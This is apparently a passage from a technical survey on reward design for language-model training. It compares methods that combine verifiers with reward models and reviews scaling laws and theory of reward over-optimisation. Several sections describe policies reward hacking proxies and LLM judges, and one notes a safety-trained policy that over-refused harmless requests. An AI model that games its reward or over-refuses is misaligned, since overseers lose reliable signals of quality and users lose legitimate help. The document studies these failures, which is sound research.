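| D: wrong answer, polished explanation | Rejects | 7 | 0.1 | −1.00 | 1.39 | −0.78 |

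With the reward model alone, training would favour D, the polished wrong answer, and discourage A. Under HERO, D's reward can't exceed 0.1 however high its reward-model score, so its advantage stays negative.

The verifier's errors remain. B, a false positive, gets the largest advantage in the group because the reward model scored its longer text above A's. If the reward model had scored B below A, B would still have an advantage of 0.78. C is a false negative, and even the top score among the rejected responses would only raise its advantage to −0.78. In a mixed group, the reward model can make a false negative's advantage less negative, but it can't make it positive.

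If the verifier rejects all four responses, perhaps because none puts its answer in the required box, HERO's rewards run from −0.1 to 0.1. Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the effect of this narrow range, so the advantages match those in the "model only" column. A correct answer that the verifier wrongly rejected can now get a positive advantage, but D gets the highest. If the developer keeps the division, the narrow range limits the reward model's influence only when the verifier accepts some responses and rejects others.

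### HERO against either reward alone

Tao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on sets of 2,000 mathematics problems. The first figure in each table cell is the average accuracy on four benchmarks that a program can check, and the second is the average on two harder-to-check benchmarks that GPT-4o graded. Before training, the model scored 48.2 and 47.1.

| Training problems | Reward model only | Verifier only | HERO |
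|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Hard to check | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Mixed | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

HERO had the highest average in every row, and did so again with a weaker 8-billion-parameter model. On individual benchmarks, it came first in 34 of 36 comparisons across the two models.

The gain was smallest on hard-to-check training problems, where one might expect a reward model to help most. After training on these problems, HERO led verifier-only training by 9.4 points on the checkable benchmarks, but the verifier-only policy had fallen below its starting accuracy. HERO's lead over training with the reward model alone was only 1.7 points. The team chose these problems by keeping ones where a model's answers had failed the verifier, so some may be difficult rather than hard to check. Even on the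 hard-to-check benchmarks, the best results came from training on easy-to-check problems, where the verifier sorts responses more reliably.

A better verifier might provide some of the same benefit. When an ordinary 7-billion-parameter language model checked the answers instead of the rules, mixed training averaged 58.0 and 63.3, both within a point of HERO. On easy-to-check problems, HERO still led by about four points.

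Most of HERO's gain on the checkable benchmarks came from giving graded rewards to responses the verifier rejected. When accepted responses all received the same reward, the policy still averaged 61.4, close to the full method's 62.0. Ranking the correct answers by quality therefore added little, but the benchmarks measure only correctness and would not reflect an improvement in clarity. A reward model ten times as large also made little difference, with an average of 62.8.

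A plain weighted sum of the verdict and the score did much worse than HERO. The paper reports 60.2 to 61.4 on hard-to-check problems, depending on the weights, compared with HERO's 73.2. That 73.2 matches HERO's accuracy on the HardVerify-Math benchmark, where the verifier alone gave 61.0. If the comparison uses that benchmark, adding the score to the verdict gained almost nothing.

Training with the reward model alone could also collapse. On hard-to-check problems, the average reward rose from below 5 to above 40 within 150 steps, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to almost zero. The figures in the table presumably come from earlier checkpoints. On easy-to-check problems, the same reward model caused no collapse.

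### Different rewards for different prompts

HERO applies both rewards to every response. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a simpler arrangement, in which reasoning problems get rule-based rewards and general requests get a reward model. For mathematics, code and logic, one rule checked the answer and another, weighted equally, checked that the reasoning was between the right tags. The developers avoided learned reward models for these problems because of the risk of reward hacking, and because retraining the models takes more computation and makes training more complex.

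The developers used two reward models for general requests. They trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and the developers kept only pairs with a clear difference. They also kept preferred and rejected responses at similar lengths across the dataset to limit length bias. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the policy's reasoning.

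The safety model also scores the reasoning, since harmful content can appear there. It was trained on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labeled "safe" or "unsafe". Unlike comparisons between responses, these labels set an absolute level for the scores.

The final stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps and used preference rewards only in the last 400. According to the revised paper, more steps with these rewards may lead to reward hacking. In one run it presents, the helpfulness reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, fell. Giving each reward its own prompts doesn't prevent this kind of damage, because the model uses the same parameters for both kinds of request.

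During the final stage, the model's score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval and from 75.6 to 92.3 on Arena-Hard. AIME accuracy rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. The developers call the gains in code marginal too, although the Codeforces rating rose from 1746 to 2029. The stage mixed both kinds of reward, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the reward models. The Arena-Hard gain needs particular caution because DeepSeek-V3 judged the helpfulness pairs using that benchmark's prompt format, so the policy may have partly learned to write answers that a similar judge would rate highly.

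This arrangement still adds some rewards together. For a general request, the total reward is the sum of the reward model's score, a format reward, and the share of the reasoning written in the target language. That share can't exceed 1, but the reward model's score has no fixed range.

### Adding yes-or-no criteria to an unbounded score

An earlier method from OpenAI handled this by fitting the weights to examples. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, started with a reward model trained only on helpfulness, with no unsafe requests in its data. They wrote their safety policy as a list of propositions about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request". A language model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each proposition is true, and the total reward is

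$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i.$$

A probability can't exceed 1, so no proposition can change the total by more than its weight. If the helpfulness model scores a full answer to a dangerous request at 3 and a polite refusal at −1, the propositions must favour the refusal by more than 4 points, or training will teach the policy to comply. The team generated responses of known rank (a good refusal, a judgmental one, and one with the forbidden content) and fitted the weights so that the total reward would rank them correctly.

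The researchers labelled only 518 responses by hand, which they used to tune the grader's instructions. But the grader had to be a capable model, since average accuracy on the propositions was 44% for the smallest model tested and 94% for the largest.

The method scored 97.1 on a measure that combines safety with not refusing harmless requests. A policy trained on human safety judgements refused too often and scored 91.7. A policy trained only for helpfulness already scored 95.8, so the propositions added 1.3 points.

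Weights fitted this way suit the range of scores in the examples. If the policy later produced a dangerous answer that the helpfulness model scored at 10, the same weights might not penalize it enough.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quark Medical Alignment*, faced the same mismatch when training a medical model at Alibaba with both rubric criteria and continuous preference scores. They warn that a reward on a larger scale can dominate the gradient. They therefore use reference-frozen normalisation, which puts every reward on a common scale using fixed statistics. A second mechanism adjusts the weights for difficulty, risk and overlap between rewards.

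Fixed statistics make the units comparable without magnifying near-ties the way GDPO can, but they do not cap the reward model's scores. If those scores climbed from 5 to 40, as they did in the collapsed run, dividing by a fixed standard deviation of 4 would still leave a rise of almost nine units. HERO's rescaling caps the scores in mixed groups, but it also stretches near-ties to the full width of the range.

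### Separate output heads

A policy can also learn accuracy and subjective qualities without a single combined reward. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents MAHALO, a system whose policy has one shared network and a separate output layer, or head, for each objective. Each head learns by DPO from pairs chosen for its objective. The model chooses each token from a weighted average of the heads' outputs, so a developer can change the weights without retraining.

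MAHALO also uses process reward models, which score a response after each step instead of only at the end. In mathematics, the training target for a step combines a label for the step itself with whether solutions continued from that step reach the right answer. For engagement, a language-model judge rates complete solutions continued from the step, and the step counts as good if most of them pass.

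On mathematics, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 71.1% for accuracy and 50.1% for engagement. DPO with a single head raised these to 72.5% and 71.6%, and MAHALO with equal weights reached 72.5% and 87.3%. Nearly all the improvement was in engagement, which a language model judged. The accuracy head alone scored 86.7% for engagement, close to the engagement head's 88.4%, so the heads specialised less than their names suggest. Much of the learning must have happened in the shared network, where training still adds the heads' losses together.

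Accuracy improved more when a process reward model guided generation by choosing the best of several candidates for each step. This raised the trained policy's accuracy to 80.0% and lowered engagement only slightly, to 85.5%. The trade-off was less favourable in tutoring conversations, where accuracy rose from 68.9% to 71.6% but engagement fell from 45.1% to 38.0%.

### What the reward model must encode beside a verifier

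A reward model used alone has to separate right answers from wrong ones. Under HERO, that ability makes no difference in a group with both accepted and rejected responses, because HERO rescales each set separately. For example, subtracting 10 from the score of every rejected response would leave all the rewards from the third step unchanged. The reward model instead has to rank responses that received the same verdict from the verifier. Among accepted responses, it should rank sound solutions above lucky guesses and false positives. Among rejected ones, it should rank correct answers in unusual notation first, then near misses, then nonsense.

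A reward model may have had little training in ranking responses that get the same result from the verifier. AceMath-7B-RM was trained mainly on problems with checkable answers and labels based on the outcome. Tao and colleagues tested how often it scored an accepted response above a rejected one for the same prompt, and found an average of 79%. But the verifier already separates those responses, so a more relevant test would use pairs of correct solutions that differ in clarity, and pairs of failed ones that differ in how much of the reasoning is sound. If the developer adds the rewards together instead of first sorting responses by the verifier's result, the reward model's scale also matters, because it determines how much style can make up for a failed check.

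The reward model also has to cover whatever the checks miss. The medical study measured how often its rubrics ranked pairs of responses correctly, depending on the flaw in one of the responses. They were right about 83% of the time when the response badly misread the user's intent, 56% when the flaw was medical risk, and 33%, worse than guessing, when the response contradicted itself. A reward model used with these rubrics would add little by detecting misread questions, but it would need to recognise contradictions and dangerous advice reliably.

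## How true quality changes as a policy is optimised against a reward model

A reward model that overlooks contradictions or overrates long answers does little harm while the policy stays close to its starting point. The harm tends to grow with training, and several training runs described so far ended with the reward still rising while quality fell. To find how far a policy can safely move from the reference policy, researchers plot the gold reward against that distance and look for the peak.

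### The founding experiment

Most of this work goes back to the 2022 experiments in which Gao and colleagues replaced human labellers with a gold model. Their models all came from the GPT-3 family and are now several generations old, but later studies still test the curves from those experiments.

Each label marked the response with the higher gold-model score as the preferred one, so the labels contained no noise. The team used these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n in some experiments and PPO in others. They set the KL penalty to zero in all but one set of PPO runs.

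They measured distance as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. For best-of-n, the formula given earlier puts the KL divergence at 5.9 nats for 1,000 samples and 10.0 nats for 60,000. The corresponding values of $d$ are 2.4 and 3.2, so sixty times as many samples increase the distance by only 30%.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a 12-million-parameter proxy chose among 10 responses, it picked "A sponge". Among 100, it picked an answer about a tornado. The proxy scored this answer much higher than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23), but the gold model scored it much lower (−0.34 against 0.48). Among 30,000, the proxy picked a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the sponge. Gold scores for a single prompt fluctuate like this, so the team averaged them over many prompts. The pothole's score also suggests that the gold model makes mistakes.

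### Two curves and their peaks

On average, the gold score rose and then fell under both methods. Gao and colleagues fitted one formula to best-of-n and another to reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method. (This $\beta$ is not the KL penalty.) Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score climbs at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the curve bends downwards.

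The slope is zero at the peak. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak is at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$, which is zero when $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. Substituting these distances into the formulas gives the height of each peak.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $\alpha/(2\beta)$ | $\exp(\alpha/\beta - 1)$ |
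| Gain at the peak | $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$ | $\beta\exp(\alpha/\beta - 1)$ |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | $\alpha/\beta$ | $\exp(\alpha/\beta)$ |

(A caption in the paper calls $\alpha/(2\beta)$ the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = 2.5$, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples. The gain disappears at 25 nats, but reaching that point would take about 200 billion samples, so nobody will observe the whole decline. For reinforcement learning with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the score peaks at 20 nats and the gain disappears at 148 nats. The decline matters more in practice for reinforcement learning, because training can continue past the peak.

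The team chose the best-of-n formula using results up to $n = 1{,}000$, then extended the experiment to $n = 60{,}000$, where the formula's predictions were still accurate. This is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to the results used to choose it. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain. Its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, so it probably fails near the start of training, as the paper acknowledges. The team kept it because the alternatives extrapolated worse or needed another constant.

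### What moves the peak

True quality peaked later and higher with larger reward models. In reinforcement learning, the same $\alpha$ fitted reward models of every size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as they grew. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 in the example above moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises the gain from 1.8 to 3.1. Because the peak is so sensitive to $\beta$, a modest error in estimating $\beta$ makes the predicted peak badly wrong.

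More preference data helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of all sizes did little better than guessing. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693, and training on 2,000 comparisons lowered it only to 0.686. Four passes over the same comparisons gave 0.684, while 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

Policy size made little difference, although Gao and colleagues had expected a larger policy to exploit the proxy sooner. They tested only two sizes. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same.

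A KL penalty didn't improve the trade-off either. It made the policy settle at a shorter distance, but the gold score at any given distance was no higher than without the penalty, so the effect was much like stopping training early. The paper warns that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

The effect of a given KL divergence depends heavily on the optimisation method. At the same divergence, reinforcement learning had both improved and over-optimised less than best-of-n. A policy can change in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the gold score, and these changes still add to the KL divergence. When gold scores are plotted against proxy scores instead, the two methods look much more alike, though reinforcement learning reaches a higher peak. A safe KL limit for best-of-n is therefore a poor guide to a safe limit for PPO.

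The formula for reinforcement learning also predicts the effect of retraining the reward model during optimisation. If the policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the total gain rises by $\beta d \log k$. In the example with $\beta = 0.4$, four stages would more than double the gain at the original peak. This prediction assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from stage to stage and that the distances add up. The 2022 experiments tested neither assumption.

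### How much gain the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the effect of the amount of preference data. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed one, based on a simplified model of what comparisons can reveal.

Imagine a huge stock of possible responses whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes a fraction $p$ of them admissible as answers. The developer has $M$ comparisons, and the policy may move at most $K$ nats from the reference policy. If $\Delta$ is the average gain in gold reward, then

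$$\Delta \;\leq\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

This combines two upper limits. One comes from the limit on KL divergence. A response chosen without any knowledge of the rewards has a normally distributed reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and raising the average reward by $\Delta$ requires a KL divergence of at least $\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$ nats. A limit of $K$ nats therefore allows a gain of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, which is two standard deviations when $K = 2$.

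The other ceiling comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, and on average at most $2pM$ of these are admissible for a given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about other responses, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. At best, the policy picks the highest of $2pM$ normal draws. The highest of $N$ such draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the option of choosing an average response instead.

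Raising $pM$ from 10,000 to 100,000 lifts the data ceiling from $4.45\sigma$ to $4.94\sigma$, so ten times the data raises the maximum possible gain by 11%. The two ceilings meet at 9.9 nats for the smaller dataset and 12.2 for the larger one, and moving the policy further can't raise the bound. Developers could in principle use these points as training budgets, but $p$ is a stylised measure of how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another, and it has no obvious measurable counterpart. A more usable result is that the budget should grow by about 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase in data.

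The bound levels off, whereas Gao and colleagues' curves fall. These results are compatible because the bound applies to the best policy obtainable from the data, and continuing to optimise a policy against a faulty proxy can make it do much worse. Aouad and colleagues also prove that, with well-chosen comparisons and an ideal proxy, the gain comes within a factor of about 1.4 of the bound when $K$ and the amount of relevant data are both large.

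To test the law, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the peak average gold reward across all amounts of optimisation. They fitted curves of the form $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ to these peaks.

With noise-free labels, the curves explained 97.0% to 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2%, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. Returns to data therefore diminish much faster than they would under a square-root relationship.

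The evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over plain $\log M$ is weaker. For the smallest proxy, the difference was within chance even without noise (99.2% against 99.0%). With noisy labels, about a third of which disagreed with the gold model's ranking, $\log M$ fitted that proxy slightly better (95.4% against 95.1%). The square root fitted statistically significantly better under both ways of optimising only for the larger proxies with noise-free labels. The two functions are hard to tell apart because $\log M$ only doubles across the experiment, from 6.4 to 12.6. Increasing the data tenfold again, to 3 million comparisons, would add 30% of the improvement seen so far if $\sqrt{\log M}$ is right, and 37% if $\log M$ is.

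Two features of the experiment limit how far developers can apply its results. The team again used a gold model in place of people and relied on it to find each peak, which a developer without a gold model couldn't do. They also didn't train any policies. Besides best-of-n, they tested exponential tilting, the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective, by reweighting the fixed pool of 8,192 responses. A real training run may not follow this exact solution.

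### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

DPO fits the policy directly to comparisons, so it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) nevertheless found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that quality rises and falls in much the same way. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven strengths of the KL penalty. Their gold standard for quality was how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset.

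The team tested DPO and two related methods, SLiC and IPO. DPO always rewards a wider gap between the preferred and rejected responses, though less and less as the gap grows. SLiC stops rewarding a wider gap once it reaches a set margin, and IPO penalises the policy for overshooting the margin as well as for falling short. Win rates rose and then fell with all three. When the KL penalty was weak, the best results often came after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model drifted furthest and declined almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Correcting DPO for length changed the curve but didn't remove the fall, so longer summaries can't fully explain it.

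Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. The results therefore support a rise and fall in win rate but do not show which formula is right.

DPO can go wrong because the comparisons leave most responses unconstrained. For example, a dataset might cover only two of three possible responses, with one labeller preferring the first to the second and another preferring the second to the first. If the reference policy gives these two responses equal probability, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also gives them equal probability. Probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 satisfy that, and so do 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98. In the second case, the policy nearly always produces a response that no labeller has seen.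 In a small simulation, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods moved substantial probability to responses outside the data.

### Newer models and exact answers

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, measured the effect in creative writing with Qwen3 models. At each step, a policy with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters wrote pairs of stories, a judge with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters picked the better story in each pair, and DPO updated the policy. The gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes, and the results are reported as Elo ratings.

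A 4-billion-parameter policy trained against a judge of the same size that wrote out its reasoning peaked at a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, the gold judge would prefer the earlier version's stories about 85% of the time. Across eight matched settings, policies lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training with reasoning judges, and 60 with judges that gave only a verdict. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the written reasoning may not be the cause of the larger drop.

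Larger policies peaked sooner under the reasoning judge, at about step 130 for the 8-billion-parameter policy and step 320 for the 4-billion one. The two smallest were still near their best when the runs ended. Gao and colleagues found in 2022 that policy size hardly matters, but they compared peaks by KL divergence rather than training steps. A larger policy may reach the same divergence in fewer steps, so the two results may not conflict.

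Stopping too early or penalising drift too heavily also limits true quality. In one series of runs with a verdict-only judge, weakening DPO's penalty from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from about 360 to 1,120, and the weakest penalty gave the best result. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, replacing a 4-billion-parameter verdict-only judge with a 14-billion-parameter one also raised the average of the five best ratings, from 1,467 to 1,630.

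The gold ratings call for some caution because the gold judge compared stories two at a time, so it could not penalise a policy for repeating itself across prompts. At the peak of one run with a verdict-only judge, 94% of the stories opened with the same line.

Tasks with known answers avoid this dependence on a gold model. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a language model on legal reasoning with GRPO. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, on a larger set of 320 questions, the model had gone from right to wrong on 141 and from wrong to right on only 4. Its answers had more citations and legal jargon, and were 86 words longer on average.

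The logged KL divergence from the starting policy was below 0.01 throughout those early steps. If these figures are per token, as training software often reports them, the total for a long answer would be much larger. Either way, a small logged value didn't mean that the policy was safe. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that policies also easily exploited language-model judges on school arithmetic, using ordinary wrong solutions rather than unusual tricks.

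Some experiments show no decline. *APLOT* (2025) used best-of-$n$ with Qwen2.5 models and a 27-billion-parameter gold model. With the paper's own reward model, the gold score rose steadily over the whole range tested. That reward model may be unusually robust, or the peak may be beyond the largest $n$ tested.

### Measurements with human ratings

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used people's ratings as the gold standard. They took existing summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated, and gave more weight to items with high proxy scores, as exponential tilting does. For a small KL divergence $K$, they show that the gain in average human rating is approximately

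$$\Delta \approx A\sqrt{K} + BK, \qquad A = \sqrt{2}\,\rho\,\sigma,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between proxy scores and human ratings and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the human ratings. The first term is therefore Aouad and colleagues' KL ceiling, $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, multiplied by the correlation. A proxy with a correlation of 0.5 initially delivers half the gain that a perfect one would. The second term bends the curve. If $B$ is negative, the formula has the same shape as the best-of-n curve from 2022, since $\sqrt{K}$ is $d$.

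The team estimated $A$ and $B$ from 30% of the items and predicted the gain on the rest. For summaries at 0.10 nats, the actual gain averaged 0.215 and the predictions were off by 0.017. Leaving out $B$ raised the error to 0.031. So correlation alone gives a fair first estimate, but the error grows as optimisation gets stronger.

Real training may gain less than this kind of reweighting. Choi and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO, using one reward model as the proxy and another as the gold standard. The gain was about half that of ideal reweighting at the same KL divergence.

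The main tests against human ratings stop at 0.10 nats, and a further set on summaries stops at 0.20. Choosing the better of two responses moves a policy 0.19 nats, so these tests cover only the start of the rise in true quality. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers judged summaries through both the rise and the fall, but that study dates from 2020 and covers a single task.

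## Why small reward errors become large policy errors

A reward model's error on a response is the score it gives minus the gold reward. Developers can estimate the typical error on responses from the reference policy, but optimisation then shifts the policy towards responses with high scores. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so optimising for the score also favours responses with large errors in their favour.

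Suppose 100 responses to a prompt are equally good, and the reward model's errors on them follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The errors average about 0 across all 100 responses. But best-of-100 sampling picks the response with the highest score, which here is the one with the largest error, 2.5 on average. This larger error comes from the selection, since the reward model is as accurate as before.

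This explains why the gold reward rises less than the proxy reward, but not yet why the gold reward eventually fell in many of the experiments described above.

### Independent noise

Let $X$ be the gold reward, $Z$ the error and $U = X + Z$ the proxy score. Assume that $X$ and $Z$ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 over the reference policy's responses. To find how much of a high score is real, look for the fraction $k$ of the score that leaves a remainder, $X - kU$, uncorrelated with the score:

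$$\mathrm{Cov}(X - kU,\, U) = \mathrm{Var}(X) - k\,\big[\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)\big] = 0.$$

With normal variables, uncorrelated means independent, so the remainder averages zero at every score. Solving for $k$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid U = u] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}\; u.$$

If quality and error have equal variances, half of any gain in proxy reward is a gain in quality. With both standard deviations at 1, best-of-100 sampling selects a response with an average proxy reward of 3.5, of which 1.8 is quality and 1.8 is error (figures are rounded). Selecting on quality alone would give an average quality of 2.5.

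Raising $n$ from 100 to 10,000 increases the real gain only from 1.8 to 2.7. Under a KL penalty, the gain grows with the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the gain takes four times the divergence. The returns diminish, but the gold reward never falls, so Gao and colleagues conclude that something else caused the falls they measured.

Some researchers think small reward errors become large policy errors mainly because the policy moves away from the responses the reward model was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data but stop being better beyond some length. In their taxonomy, Manheim and Garrabrant call this extremal Goodhart and the effect of noise regressional Goodhart. Padding that leaves quality unchanged acts more like noise, since quality then rises less than the score but doesn't fall.

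### Heavy-tailed errors

The shape of the error distribution matters as well as its variance. An error $Z$ is heavy-tailed if very large values are rare but not exponentially rare, meaning that $e^{at}\,P(Z > t)$ goes to infinity as $t$ grows, for every positive $a$. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL limit gives no protection against such errors.

Their proof constructs a policy that behaves like the reference policy almost all the time. With a small probability $c/t$, it produces a response whose error exceeds $t$. These responses raise the average score by at least about $c$, and the KL divergence is roughly

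$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(Z > t)}.$$

The table shows this cost, in nats, for a gain of at least 10 points.

| Chance of an error above $t$ under the reference policy | $t = 1{,}000$ | $t = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| $t^{-3}$ (heavy tail) | 0.15 | 0.0003 |
| $e^{-t}$ | 9.9 | 10 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 5,000 | 5 million |

With the heavy tail, the policy can gain the same 10 points with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If quality has a light tail, such a small divergence can't change its average much, so the gold reward stays where it started. Using a KL penalty instead of a limit doesn't help, because the score can grow without bound while the penalty shrinks to zero. The formula for the optimal policy $\pi^*$ also fails, because it divides by an infinite total.

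Language models don't strictly meet the assumption, because their responses have limited length and a reward model's scores therefore have a maximum. To check whether extreme scores are still common enough to matter, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on random text. They also tested the larger one on responses from a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, although the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous.

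They also searched for text that the larger model would score too highly. The best result was so unlikely under the chat model that producing it 1% of the time would move the policy 13 nats away from it and raise the average score by less than 0.03. A stronger search could overturn this finding if it revealed huge scores on text the policy might plausibly write. The test also covers only two reward models, both more than two years old.

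Bounded rewards, such as a verifier's 0 or 1 or a normalised rubric score, can't have heavy tails. But capping a reward has a drawback when the real stakes are unbounded. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent that would have no incentive to avoid very large losses if its reward didn't reflect them.

### Errors that depend on quality

Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit if the reward error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, so they suspect that the declines in Gao and colleagues' experiments came from errors that depend on quality.

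One of their examples shows how little dependence is needed. Quality follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model scores very good and very bad responses exactly, but for responses with quality between −1 and 1, its errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The score is therefore unbiased at every level of quality.

Now keep only the responses that score above a threshold. With the threshold at 0, average quality is 0.56, and with the threshold at 1 it is 0.74. Raising the threshold to 3 lowers average quality to 0.34, because lucky middling responses now outnumber excellent ones. (At extreme thresholds, average quality climbs again towards 1. The paper gives this limit as 0, which appears to be a slip.)

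### Rare errors and low averages

A reward model can also be accurate on nearly everything the reference policy writes and still ruin the policy trained on it. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) show this in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, using a reference policy that almost always gives a good response and a reward that overrates the rare bad ones. The example below adds ordinary variation in quality and uses invented numbers.

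Suppose that for 999 of every 1,000 responses from the reference policy, the gold reward is 1 or −1, in equal shares, and the reward model scores them exactly. The remaining response has a gold reward of −3, but the reward model gives it 2. On the reference policy's responses, the score has a correlation of 0.99 with the gold reward and ranks 99.6% of pairs of unequal quality correctly. A test on 500 responses has a 61% chance of including none that the reward model scores wrongly. The table gives the optimal policy for several strengths of the KL penalty.

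| $\beta$ | KL (nats) | Bad responses | Average proxy reward | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.2% | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.5% | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.4% | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| 0.2 | 1.58 | 22.9% | 1.23 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 6.66 | 97.8% | 1.98 | −2.91 |

The gold reward rises while the policy is mostly learning to prefer good ordinary responses. Once almost all of its ordinary responses are good, the policy can raise its score further only by producing the bad response that the reward model overrates. The rarity of that response does little to prevent this, because moving all of a policy's probability onto responses that originally had probability $\varepsilon$ takes only $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ nats of KL divergence, which is 6.9 for one in a thousand and 13.8 for one in a million.

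Regret measures the damage. It is how far a policy falls short, on the objective with the gold reward and the KL penalty, of the best policy for that objective. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove a bound, which in the notation used here is

$$\text{regret} \;\leq\; \frac{1}{2\beta}\; C\; \mathrm{Var}_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{error}).$$

The variance is over the reference policy's responses. The coverage factor $C$ is the largest ratio of a response's probability after training to its probability before, across training on any reward on the line between the proxy and the gold reward. In the example, the variance is 0.025 at every $\beta$. With $\beta$ at 1, $C$ is 4.8, and the bound is 0.06 against an actual regret of 0.02. With $\beta$ at 0.1, $C$ is 978, and the bound is 122 against an actual regret of 4.5.

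A limit on the reward model's error for every response would be much safer than a low average error. If every error is at most $\delta$ in size, no policy's average reward is off by more than $\delta$, so the policy that maximizes the proxy has a true average reward within $2\delta$ of the best policy's. But no sample of responses can establish that limit.

The argument assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, which real training may not. Training can't reinforce a response that the policy never samples, and in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, some rare triggers disappeared before the policy could exploit them. But a network can also learn a bad behavior from common responses and extend it to rare ones. The argument matters in practice because accuracy on ordinary responses may not reliably predict quality after training. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a verifier,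 it became more accurate on a fixed test set but worse as a reward.

### Can a proxy be safe to optimise?

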